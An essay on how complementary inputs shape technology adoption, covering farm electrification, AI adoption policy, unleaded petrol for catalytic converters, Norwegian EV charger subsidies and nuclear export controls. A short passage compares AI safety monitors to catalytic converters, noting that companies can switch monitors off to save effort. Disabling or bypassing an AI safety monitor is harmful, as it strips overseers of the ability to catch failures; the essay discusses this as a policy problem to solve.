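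The productivity gains were large when they came. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 percent a year, and David and Wright found an acceleration in 13 of 14 major industry groups. They attribute only part of it to electricity. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring and kept workers for longer. These changes would probably have produced part of the surge even without electrification.

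### Lines, wiring and appliances for farms

Farms had a simpler problem. Hardly anyone would sell them electricity, because a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. By 1930, only about 10 percent of American farms had electricity, compared with 85 percent of other homes.

In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money for power lines. Most of the money went to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback 2013) describes how the agency worked. It lent for 25 years at 3 percent or less, when similar loans cost about 6 percent, and made separate five-year loans for wiring houses. It also trained the cooperatives' managers and bookkeepers, and wrote a model law on electric cooperatives that 23 states had passed by 1940. Its engineers redesigned the lines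 so that poles could stand twice as far apart, which helped cut the cost of a line from $2,000 a mile to $850. A typical project borrowed $230,000 to reach about 800 customers, or roughly $290 each. Within five years the loans had connected more than 956,000 farms, and the number of farms with electricity had more than doubled.

Other agencies helped people pay for the equipment they needed to use electricity. From 1934 the Electric Home and Farm Authority financed appliance purchases, and the Federal Housing Administration backed loans for wiring and other home improvements.

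Measuring the effect is difficult because the agency chose where to lend. It preferred places near the existing grid, where wholesale power was cheap and cooperatives could repay, and those places might have prospered anyway. Kitchens and Fishback therefore followed the same counties over time and controlled for their distance from the grid in 1935. They also found no relationship between the loans of 1935 to 1940 and changes in the same counties during the 1920s, which makes it less likely that the agency had picked counties that were already doing well. The loans raised crop output per farm and per acre, and limited the decline in land values and in the number of farms. The effects outside farming were small. Borrowers repaid nearly everything, so the programme cost taxpayers little.

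Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, compared rural counties at different distances from new power plants. More than 600 large plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and farms close to one tended to get electricity sooner. Utilities chose the sites mainly for low costs and urban demand, and rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so a rural county's distance from a new plant was partly luck. From changes in property values and incomes, Lewis and Severnini estimate that the average rural household would have given up 24 percent of a year's income for access. By 2000, long after everyone was connected, counties with early access had 15 percent more people than similar counties that got electricity later.

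Lewis and Severnini attribute part of these gains to the credit that let nearly every household buy appliances. This is plausible, but they cannot measure the effect because credit was available across the country, leaving no comparison group without it. A small trial in Red Wing, Minnesota, in the 1920s offers limited support. Eight farms received electricity and free use of appliances and machinery, and they used 50 percent more power than the planners had expected. The grid's arrival changed little in Rwanda, where Masselus (2024) followed 41 rural communities for up to ten years after it reached them. Almost half the households in connected communities still had no connection, and those with one used little electricity and did not increase their use over time. Rwandan villagers are much poorer than American farmers were, so a lack of credit cannot explain the whole difference. Even so,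 a grid connection alone should not be expected to produce the American results.

### Ordinary engineers

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has applied this history to rivalry between countries. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he argues that the country that spreads a general purpose technology through the most industries gains more than the country that invents it first or dominates the new industry, though many governments assume the opposite. The interviewer in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) quotes Ding's book as saying that, for spreading a technology, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most".

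Machine tools are Ding's main example. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and made very sophisticated tools, but American manufacturers used machine tools in more industries. Ding attributes this to the supply of mechanical engineers. Britain trained too few, while Germany trained many but taught them theory and left them poorly connected to industry. In the United States, the Morrill Act of 1862 funded colleges that taught the mechanical arts, and within a few decades the number of universities grew from fewer than twenty to more than a hundred. The later example is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never spread computers through its service industries as the United States did.

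The argument fits what Devine and David found inside factories. As a theory of national power, it rests on only a few industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages, including an enormous domestic market. It is also hard to tell whether engineers spread the machines or growing industries created jobs for engineers. But the thesis can be useful here even if it does not explain the rise of nations. If ordinary users need trained people and shared methods before they can benefit, so do most of the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids, while a small group of skilled attackers may need much less.

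### What AI adoption waits for

Ding thinks AI qualifies as a general purpose technology, partly because inventors in more fields cite machine-learning patents than biotechnology patents. Ding said in 2022 that AI may take four decades to affect national productivity if it follows the earlier pattern. A Census Bureau survey found that only 3 percent of American firms used AI in 2018. That was before chatbots, and use is far wider now, but counts of users have the same weakness as Devine's horsepower figures, because they treat a law firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that investment in AI had passed $1 trillion, but that figure is also weak evidence of how many buyers have changed the way they work.

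The complements AI lacks today resemble those electric power lacked in 1900. Ding expects firms to need people who can monitor AI systems, engineers who can adapt a general model to a particular industry, and standard methods that make this adaptation easier for everyone else. Communication skills may matter as much as engineering skills when the work consists of instructing AI agents. Firms may also delay adopting AI until someone can protect their confidential data and, for many jobs, until the systems are reliable enough.

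Four decades nevertheless looks too long for AI adoption. A manufacturer who wanted unit drive had to buy new machines and often a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers and networks that AI runs on. AI can also supply some of its own complements, such as by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or teaching staff to use it. The remaining changes are ones that people have to agree on, such as who answers for a mistake and which jobs to redesign. A hospital can install a new model in an afternoon, but it may take a year to decide which doctor signs off on the model's advice.

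### Slowing adoption to buy time

Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might try to slow these complements, for example by taxing business use, restricting access to company data or requiring licences for AI installers. The theory of general purpose technologies offers some support for this approach, because if fewer firms use AI, developers earn less from improving it and should invest less in the next model. Electric utilities similarly needed many customers to justify the big steam turbines that made power cheap, so a tax on factory motors in 1910 would probably have kept electricity expensive for everyone.

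The link between adoption and technical progress is weaker for AI because investors pay for new models years before the sales arrive, and because developers use their own models. General Electric did not have to wait for outside manufacturers to discover group drive, since it had its own factories, motors and engineers. An AI laboratory is in a still better position because it can use its models to improve the next ones, with its own data and with staff who know the system better than any customer could. Adoption could therefore fall substantially before progress inside the laboratories slowed noticeably.

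The supply of these complements is also hard to control. Thousands of colleges, consultants and software companies train staff and reorganise offices, and none of them is a bottleneck. A government could raise their costs, but it would have to do so across the whole economy.

Holding back use would also build up an overhang of unused capability. In the factories, such an overhang took a decade to release because owners had to build new plants. With AI it could take months, since a customer can switch to a much stronger model without buying equipment. Society would then face a stronger system with less practice, because staff would not have learned where such systems fail and courts would have few earlier cases to go by. Factory architects learned to design for unit drive by building factories, and there is no obvious way to learn the equivalent for AI without using it.

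Practice also brings risk, because an organisation that relies on AI has more to lose when the AI fails. A power company that keeps AI out of its control room cannot suffer a blackout from an AI error there, and it keeps the operators who know how to run the grid by hand. Slow adoption also gives workers more time to change jobs. These are good reasons to delay particular uses that are themselves dangerous, but delay does little to prevent dangers that begin in the laboratory.

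### Speeding the uses that reduce risk

In 2025, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed speeding up selected uses of AI that help people manage serious risks, rather than slowing adoption in general. Their examples include forecasting, fact-checking, treaty verification, early detection of new pathogens, and AI safety research.

They would do this by supplying complements, much as the Rural Electrification Administration did. An application may need specialised training data, a test that measures how well a system does the task, or *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out a long job in steps. As AI takes over more research, progress on an application will also depend on how much computing power people assign to it. Other obstacles have little to do with AI, such as a clumsy interface or a government office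 that does not trust the results.

The proposal assumes only that the market would build some of these tools late. The researchers expect to gain a few weeks or months in popular areas and perhaps years in neglected ones. During rapid progress, a few months could determine whether a safeguard arrives before the danger. The work also needs no general agreement, because one group can build a dataset on its own, whereas a delay usually fails if a single large developer ignores it.

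Rural electrification partly supports the idea. The technology was decades old, suppliers had neglected a group of users, and a modest programme brought them access years sooner. But the agency refused to lend where wholesale power was too expensive for a line ever to pay for itself. Similarly, if the underlying models cannot yet do a task, people will not use even a polished interface for it, and the money would do more good if spent on data that later models can learn from.

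The main objection is that this work also speeds up AI in general. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, every valuable new use of a general technology is a reason to improve it. Tests are a particular worry because developers treat them as targets, and a system trained to pass a test of careful reasoning may also get better at many other things. The history of farm electrification gives some grounds for concern too. Electricity did little at first for the rural economy outside farming, but over the following decades the counties that got it early also gained jobs in construction, services and trade.

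Forethought considers some spillover acceptable if the safeguard speeds up more than other AI does. Suppose a project brings a pathogen detector forward by a year and all other AI by two weeks. The detector gains about fifty weeks on any AI-designed pathogen. But every other danger from AI also arrives two weeks sooner, and the legislators and inspectors who need only time lose those two weeks. The spillover from a single tool is probably smaller than that, because a few public health agencies create far less demand than businesses do. A widely used test could cause more, because it is easy to copy and can influence every developer at once.

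The objection is strongest for research on AI safety. One critic of the proposal thought most of the effort should go into safety research, because politicians and companies will pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway. But a system that can design and run safety experiments can probably do the same for capability experiments, and laboratories have a strong incentive to use it for both. So the application that most needs outside help may also be the one that most speeds up general AI.

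Complements with little use outside their intended application are safer investments. Records of past outbreaks, for example, help a pathogen detector far more than they help a coding assistant. A treaty inspectorate that has tested AI verification tools and knows when to distrust them adds almost nothing to anyone's ability to train a stronger model. Inspectors need years to learn when to trust such tools, and they can begin with the ones they already have.

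## Unleaded petrol and charging stations

Cleaner cars needed unleaded petrol in the 1970s and public chargers in the 2010s, complements that other cars could do without. In both cases a government intervened before there were enough customers to make supplying the complement profitable.

### Petrol for catalytic converters

A catalytic converter in a car's exhaust turns carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel and nitrogen oxides into less harmful gases. Lead ruins it by coating the catalyst, the material that makes the reactions happen. Refiners had added lead to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its octane, which keeps fuel from burning too early in the engine. Converters were therefore of little use until drivers could buy unleaded petrol.

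Congress created the need for converters in 1970, when it tightened the Clean Air Act. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), 1975 model year cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 cars. In January 1973 the agency also ordered larger filling stations to sell at least one grade of unleaded petrol from 1 July 1974, just before the 1975 models arrived.

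The order applied to any station that had sold at least 200,000 gallons in a year. About 45 percent of stations met this threshold, and they sold two thirds of the country's petrol. Drivers could then expect to find unleaded petrol in most places, while small stations avoided the cost of supplying another grade.

The oil companies sued, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld nearly all of the order in *Amoco Oil Company et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974). The judges noted that making petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. Keeping it free of lead during delivery was harder, because years of leaded fuel had left lead in the tanks, pipes and lorries. Petrol that averaged more than 0.03 grams of lead a gallon damaged converters, so the agency set a maximum of 0.05 grams and expected the average to settle at a safe level. The companies wanted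 a maximum of 0.07 grams because they doubted they could always meet the lower limit, although 54 of 55 New York stations already selling unleaded petrol met it.

They also argued that the agency should have left the matter to the market. The court accepted that stations would choose to sell unleaded petrol once enough cars needed it. But only about a tenth of the cars on the road were new, and nobody knew how many of the 1975 models would have converters. Carmakers and filling stations each had reason to wait for the other, like the loom maker and the motor maker.

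Catalytic converters need unleaded petrol, and in July 1975 Canada and Mexico were the only countries besides the United States that sold it. EPA's *Working Catalysts Required on Imported Cars* (1975) announced that anyone who had driven a converter-equipped car in any other country had to fit a new converter before bringing the car back.

The court expected converters on many 1975 models and on most or all 1976 models. Sales of unleaded petrol then grew over a much longer period, as people replaced their old cars. In 1974 only one company, Amoco, was delivering it on a large scale. Around the middle of 1985 the trade magazine Automotive Fleet put unleaded petrol at about 62 percent of sales, so leaded petrol still had more than a third of the market eleven years after the order took effect.

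### Drivers who bought the wrong fuel

Some of that leaded petrol went into cars with converters. In agency surveys, 13.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded in 1982, and 15.5 percent in 1983. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, the agency's own economic analysis, thought the true rate was probably higher, since owners could decline to have their cars tested. Most cars built after 1981 emitted six times as much unburnt fuel, four times as much carbon monoxide and twice as much nitrogen oxides once lead had poisoned their converters.

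Carmakers had tried to prevent this with narrow filler openings that accepted only the nozzle of an unleaded pump. But leaded petrol had higher octane and was cheaper. In 1985 it cost an average of $1.12 a gallon, against $1.20 for unleaded regular, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Retail Motor Gasoline and On-Highway Diesel Fuel Prices*. The surveys counted cars, so they cannot show how many owners wanted the lower price and how many wanted the higher octane.

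Most of the price gap had little to do with the cost of making the fuel. Schwartz and colleagues found a difference of about seven cents at the pump but less than two cents at the refinery. They suggested that the margin on leaded petrol was low because filling stations advertised it cheaply to draw in customers, or because drivers who bought it shopped around more.

At a price difference of seven cents a gallon, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at 15 miles to the gallon would save about $47 on petrol by misfuelling. Leaded petrol wore out spark plugs and exhausts, which Schwartz and colleagues estimated cost roughly $17 a year, but the driver still saved money overall. At a difference of two cents, the driver would have saved only $13 on petrol and lost money overall.

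Federal law punished stations that put leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded, but not owners who did it themselves, so misfuelling was hard to police. In 1982 it was less than half as common in areas with emissions inspections as elsewhere, although the gap then narrowed. Inspecting all the other cars that needed unleaded petrol would have cost about $650 million a year. Refiners could remove nearly all the lead remaining in leaded petrol for less than that.

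The agency chose to restrict the lead, cutting the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. The main reason was health, since lead from petrol was getting into children's blood, but the limit also reduced the incentive to misfuel. With so little lead allowed, ordinary leaded petrol would cost more to make than unleaded. In its main estimates, the agency assumed that four fifths of misfuelling would stop.

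### Trading the right to use lead

From late 1982 refineries could trade their lead allowances. Under a limit of 1.1 grams of lead a gallon, one refinery could use 1.2 grams if another that produced the same amount of leaded petrol used 1.0 and sold it the difference. In 1985 they could also save unused allowances for the following two years. This helped small refineries most, because they often lacked the equipment to raise octane in other ways.

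Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, report that traded lead rights rose from about 7 percent of all lead used in 1983 to more than 50 percent in 1987. They estimate that saving rights for later cut the industry's costs by more than $225 million. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy Induced Technology Adoption*, followed refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found signs that trading led to more efficient decisions about new equipment. Refineries that could replace lead cheaply had a reason to do more than the limit required, while others could buy rights and invest later.

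The programme also attracted businesses that nobody had planned for. Some large service stations mixed alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered the lead in each gallon, and sold the allowances this created. About 300 of these blenders reported trades at the start of 1985, and twice as many did a year later. Their reports were full of errors, and some traders sold allowances based on petrol that did not exist. Newell and Rogers still judge the programme a success, and point out that the blenders had probably found a cheap way to reduce lead.

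The catalytic converter had already been on sale for about seven years when trading began, so none of this launched it. Trading made it cheaper to withdraw leaded petrol, which was ruining converters, at a time when unleaded petrol was already widely available. Tight limits on lead in 1974 would have hurt the owners of nearly every car on the road.

### What the fuel order added to the emission standards

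Newell and Rogers attribute about 36 percent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries, and the rest to the replacement of old cars. This split does not isolate the effect of the 1974 fuel order, because new cars needed unleaded petrol to meet the emission standards, and the order helped make it available.

The emission standards were necessary because few people would choose to pay for a converter when the cleaner air benefits everyone else. Without the standards, the fuel order would have put a more expensive petrol on sale to drivers who didn't need it. The standards also depended on the fuel order, since leaded petrol would soon have ruined the converters.

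The fuel order may have made converters more common than the standards alone required. In April 1973 the agency postponed the 90 percent cut and set weaker limits for 1975. California's limits still required a converter on every new car, but the agency thought most models sold elsewhere could comply without one. General Motors nevertheless told Congress that it would probably put converters on most, and perhaps all, of its cars nationwide. It expected better performance and a wider margin of safety in meeting the limits, with no loss of fuel economy. The company could hardly have sold such cars in Ohio or Texas if drivers there had been unable to find unleaded petrol.

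This suggests that the order had an effect of its own, but the size of that effect is unknown. Ford faced the same limits and could count on the same fuel, yet it planned converters for only about 15 percent of its cars outside California. The order also took effect nationwide at once, which left no states without it for comparison. The D.C. Circuit's warning that the new car market might collapse without unleaded petrol was never tested. Since the court also expected the market to supply the fuel eventually, the order probably helped mainly by preventing a shortage in the first year or two.

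### Electric cars and chargers

When a second person in a neighbourhood buys an electric car, it becomes more profitable for someone to install a charger nearby, which both owners can then use. Economists call this an *indirect network effect*, because the first owner benefits from the charger but gains nothing directly from the second car. The effect works in both directions, since more chargers also lead more people to buy electric cars.

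A simple model shows how a subsidy spreads through such a market. Let *q* be the percentage change in the number of electric cars and *n* the percentage change in the number of chargers:

*q* = *s* + *a* × *n*

*n* = *t* + *b* × *q*

Here *s* is the direct effect of a purchase subsidy on cars, and *t* is the direct effect of a charger subsidy on chargers. The number *a* measures how strongly car buyers respond to chargers, and *b* how strongly charging companies respond to cars. Combining the two equations gives

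*q* = (*s* + *a* × *t*)/(1 − *a* × *b*)

as long as *a* × *b* is below 1. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, for instance, a purchase subsidy that would raise the number of electric cars by 10 percent on its own raises it by 12.5 percent once charging companies have responded. A larger *b* strengthens both kinds of subsidy in the same proportion. A larger *a* helps the charger subsidy more, because that subsidy reaches car buyers only through chargers.

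These numbers are hard to measure, because a city with many chargers and many electric cars may simply have many people who like electric cars. *The Market for Electric Vehicles* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2017) studied quarterly sales and charger installations in 353 American metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2013, and found that electric cars and chargers each led to more of the other. The market was very young, and the number of public charging stations grew by 700 percent in those three years, according to Yu and Tong. The paper also considered the effect of spending the $924.2 million in tax incentives for buyers on charging stations instead. According to the economist Katalin Springel's account of the results, this would have doubled electric car sales.

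### Norway's chargers

*Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets* (Springel 2021) covers Norway, where electric cars rose from almost none of new car sales in 2010 to more than 20 percent in 2015. The government exempted electric cars from a 25 percent value-added tax and from a registration tax that raised the price of an average petrol or diesel car by about half. National and county authorities also helped pay for public chargers.

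Springel used records of every new car registered in those six years and the opening dates of public chargers. To measure how chargers affected electric car sales, Springel used differences between counties and years in subsidies to charging companies, which should affect car buyers only through the chargers they pay for. To measure how electric car sales affected the number of chargers, Springel used the density of petrol stations. Where stations are few, they compete less and petrol costs more, which gives drivers a reason to go electric that is unrelated to chargers.

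Neither method is perfect. Officials might have offered more money for chargers where they expected electric cars to sell well, although most had made their plans before the market took off. Petrol stations are also sparse in thinly populated counties, which differ from cities in many other ways. When a county raised its subsidy for an ordinary charger by 10,000 kroner (about $1,240), electric car sales were 14.6 percent higher on average, but hybrid sales did not change. This is reassuring, because hybrids should have sold better too if the subsidies had merely followed environmentally minded buyers. Subsidies for fast chargers had no clear effect on how many chargers companies built.

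Springel then simulated the market with and without each subsidy. Every 100 million kroner spent on chargers led to 1,423 additional electric cars, at about $8,700 each, while the same amount spent on purchase subsidies led to 502, at about $24,700 each. This is partly because purchase subsidies also go to everyone who would have bought an electric car anyway.

But these are averages for two programmes of very different sizes. The purchase subsidies accounted for 20,193 additional cars and the charger subsidies for 1,786, so at those rates Norway spent about 4 billion kroner on purchase subsidies and 126 million on charger subsidies. A charger programme thirty times as large would have been much less effective per krone. Together the two subsidies added about 23,000 cars, roughly a thousand more than the sum of their separate effects, because each made the other more useful.

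### Why the advantage shrinks

In a second set of simulations, Springel started with no subsidies and increased either charger subsidies or purchase subsidies. Charger subsidies were more effective at low levels of spending, but the benefit of spending more on them fell quickly, and beyond a certain budget purchase subsidies did better. The best use of a given budget was usually a mixture of the two.

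The first few chargers in a county make long journeys possible. Later ones mostly save drivers a detour or a queue, and many owners charge at home overnight anyway. In Springel's model, buyers respond to the percentage increase in chargers, so going from 10 to 20 affects a buyer as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which costs a hundred times as much.

That is partly an assumption. Springel chose a formula in which each extra charger matters less than the one before, though it fits the Norwegian data well. Delacrétaz, Lanz and van Dijk (2021) provide a useful check in *Technology adoption and early network infrastructure provision in the market*, which uses a more flexible formula. They studied 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. For places that had no chargers at first, they compared sales after the first ones opened with sales in a weighted combination of similar places. Their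 results also support building chargers early. The researchers suggest that "range anxiety", the fear of running out of power far from a charger, is part of the reason. If so, the first chargers may reassure even people who seldom use them.

The feedback between cars and chargers also weakens as the network grows. Springel found that early on, a higher price for the Nissan Leaf reduced sales of other electric models. Fewer Leafs on the road meant fewer chargers for everyone, which outweighed the usual shift of buyers to rival models. This effect was strongest when chargers were scarce.

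The ranking could also differ elsewhere. According to Springel, it depends on how strongly buyers respond to prices and to chargers, and on how readily companies build chargers when a government helps to pay for them. Chargers were the better buy in Norway in 2012, but they may not be in a country whose electric cars can already go 400 miles. Such a country may even be able to end the subsidies, because electric and petrol cars are close substitutes and, according to the theory of directed technical change, temporary support can be enough in that case.

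### A complement specific to the cleaner technology

Unleaded petrol and chargers both did little to help the dirtier technology they competed with. A petrol car cannot use a charger. Most older cars could run on unleaded petrol, but their owners would have paid several cents more a gallon for lower octane, and their cars had no catalytic converter to protect.

This makes it much simpler to decide whether to supply such a complement. With a shared input, a government has to know whether safety or capability responds more to it. If the input is specific to the safer technology, a larger supply helps as long as that technology responds at all. More chargers may even reduce sales of petrol cars, because some people who buy an electric car would otherwise have bought a petrol one. The government can still waste money on chargers nobody needs, but it is unlikely to speed up the wrong technology.

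Whether a complement is specific depends on the comparison. Unleaded petrol favoured cars with catalytic converters over cars without them. It also helped carmakers keep selling petrol cars under strict emission limits, so it did not favour trains or electric cars over petrol ones. Similarly, software that works only with a company's safety monitor favours monitored AI systems over unmonitored ones, but if it makes customers more willing to buy AI, it also raises more money to build stronger models.

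It also matters whether the safer technology can run on the old input. A fully electric car cannot burn petrol, so its owner cannot misfuel it. A car with a catalytic converter ran well enough on leaded petrol, and the owner saved money while other people breathed the exhaust. AI safety monitors are closer to the converter, because a company can switch them off if they slow down its work. The remedy for misfuelling was to remove the saving. A cloud provider could do much the same by including monitoring in the price of running a model, so that customers would save nothing by switching it off.

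## Nuclear fuel for weapons and research reactors

Governments made complements such as petrol and chargers easier to get, but they have mostly tried to keep the material for nuclear weapons scarce. A weapon needs uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and neither occurs in nature in usable form. *Enrichment* plants raise the proportion of uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. *Reprocessing* plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant can also make fuel for power stations, which gives any country a civilian reason to want them.

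The Carnegie Endowment (2017) calls these two technologies the "technical chokepoint to the bomb", and Iraq's experience supports the description. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that Iraq tried one enrichment method after another between 1981 and 1991, spent many billions of dollars and never built a weapon. Designing a bomb can also be an obstacle, and Pakistan would probably have struggled without the design China gave it. But a design is information that a government needs to obtain only once, while every bomb needs its own material. Producing that material takes a large plant, and inspectors can count and weigh what comes out.

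No other input can replace fissile material in a nuclear weapon, so its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is close to zero. Uranium and plutonium can replace each other, though, so a policy that blocks only one may achieve little.

### Atoms for Peace and the suppliers' group

The United States kept atomic technology secret until 1953, when President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed sharing it for civilian use. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, a history drawn from British archives, describes one of the first big exports, a research reactor that Canada supplied to India. The sale came without *safeguards*, the inspections and accounts that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Canada had agreed to it before the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out those inspections. In May 1974 India set off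 a nuclear explosion with the help of Canadian and American technology.

Exports from that period have taken a long time to undo. Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor was a 1960s Atoms for Peace project, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Venezuela shut it down in the early 1990s, but the last 13.5 kilograms of its uranium left only in 2026, as Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports.

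Two months after the Indian test, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, discussed bringing the main exporters together. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In February 1978 fifteen governments published common guidelines. Members would sell listed nuclear equipment only under safeguards and only if the buyer promised not to use it for explosions. They would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and a customer could not use an imported plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

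The guidelines left a large gap, because a customer had to accept inspection of what it imported but not of anything else it had built. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted inspections to cover all of a customer's nuclear facilities, but France refused. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and wanted to judge each sale separately. The Carter administration, which took office in 1977, cared more about stopping reprocessing and pursued that in another forum. The group did not meet for fourteen years after September 1977.

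The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led the members to meet again in 1991. By 1992 they had agreed to require inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, and to control *dual-use goods*, industrial products that also have nuclear uses. The group had 48 member governments by 2021, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2021). It did not accept President George W. Bush's 2004 proposal to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it.

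### The Khan network

During the fourteen years without meetings, Pakistan bought much of what it needed for an enrichment plant. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, gave Pakistan centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO in 1974. He returned home the next year to run the enrichment programme, and by 1977 he was placing orders with URENCO's suppliers. The United States was focused on the plutonium route. The policy succeeded there in March 1977, when France told Pakistan that it would cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant, but by 1978 Pakistan had working centrifuges.

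Khan mostly bought goods that were not on the suppliers' list, such as inverters, electrical devices common in lifts. British officials learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, and realised that it was probably building centrifuges. The suppliers had discussed such "grey area" goods but reached no agreement. Officials in the British trade department worried about harming ordinary exports, and did not accept a national control on inverters until October 1978. Britain then had to approach other governments one at a time, starting with five whose firms it believed made inverters. It did not ask the Soviet Union because it feared the Soviets would exploit the matter politically. Common controls on dual-use goods came only in 1992.

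Kroenig reports that China, which was outside the group, also helped Pakistan, supplying highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. From 1987 to 2002, Pakistan in turn passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea with Khan's help. Libya later gave up its programme, while North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. Letting one buyer through therefore did much more harm than adding one nuclear power, because that buyer could supply others and no agreement restrained it.

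This fits the argument in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) that competition among suppliers determines whether denial works. Smugglers also adapt, and *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises supply controls for leaving officials to react to each new method instead of anticipating it. A careful buyer can also use a list of forbidden goods to work out which goods are still allowed.

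### Does nuclear help lead to nuclear weapons?

Kroenig's study examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, or 5,901 *country-years* (one country observed for one year). It counted nuclear assistance as "sensitive" only if it involved helping to design or build weapons, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such assistance. Kroenig estimated the risk that a country would acquire nuclear weapons in a given year, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivals, allies and form of government.

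Sensitive help raised that risk by 711 percent. A country with a one in a thousand chance in a given year would have had about an eight in a thousand chance with such help. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar countries that had received nothing, the increase was more than 1,200 percent. Among the 18 countries that were already trying to build weapons, it was 338 percent.

These percentages rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The result holds if any one of the three is removed, but suppliers choose whom to help, and they may choose countries already determined to succeed. The smaller figure for countries with weapons programmes is the most useful, because all of those countries at least wanted a bomb. Kroenig's case studies are less convincing. He argues that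 Egypt failed for lack of help, after the Soviet Union and China both turned it down, but the study's own list has France helping Egypt with reprocessing from 1980.

Domestic industry mattered much more than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and had a large electricity supply faced about thirty times the risk of those that did not. Export controls cannot remove this industrial capacity, and more countries reach that level every decade.

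In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) defined help much more broadly, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Iran, for example, ran secret plutonium experiments from 1988 to 1992 with material it had irradiated in its research reactor.

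Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no such link for power stations. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. Including reactors under construction reversed the order, to 0.51 percent for countries with reactors and 0.20 percent for those without. Miller also ran nine statistical models with different definitions and controls. Nuclear energy was associated with a slightly lower risk in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

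Here too the cases are few. The 0.17 percent reflects a single programme, Argentina's, in 592 country-years, and scholars still dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Miller acknowledges that such rare events make a real effect hard to detect. But 28 countries had power reactors running or under construction and did not pursue weapons at any time up to 2009. Seven of these countries inherited their reactors at independence, and several of the 28, such as Japan and Finland, were in dangerous regions.

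Miller argues that policy changed the effect of the technology. Power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but they also attract foreign intelligence services and inspectors. They make a country dependent on imported fuel and parts, which it could lose if caught cheating. In 1978 the United States began to export only to countries that allowed inspection of all their nuclear facilities. A supplier has this leverage only if it sells something, and *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2020) makes the same case for nuclear assistance.

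The three studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Kroenig studied the plants that make weapons material, and Miller studied power reactors. Fuhrmann studied almost every kind of nuclear agreement, including those with more than twenty countries that never began building a power reactor. I think together they support strictly denying enrichment and reprocessing technology, and selling reactors only with inspection and a continuing fuel supply. The evidence on training and research reactors is harder to reconcile, since Miller deliberately left them out.

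### What delay achieves

A supply control may be useful even if it fails to stop a nuclear programme. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch studied the secondary effects of these controls. Governments that could not buy what they needed had to take slower, less reliable routes, and some gave up.

Suppose that a programme takes eight years with imported plants and sixteen without, and that each year there is a 5 percent chance that the government abandons it, perhaps after a change of leader or pressure from an ally. About 66 percent of programmes would finish with imports and 44 percent without, even though the controls only delayed them. These numbers are invented, but delay reduces the chance of finishing whenever there is some chance of abandonment each year. The effect is weakest for the most determined governments, which are often the most worrying.

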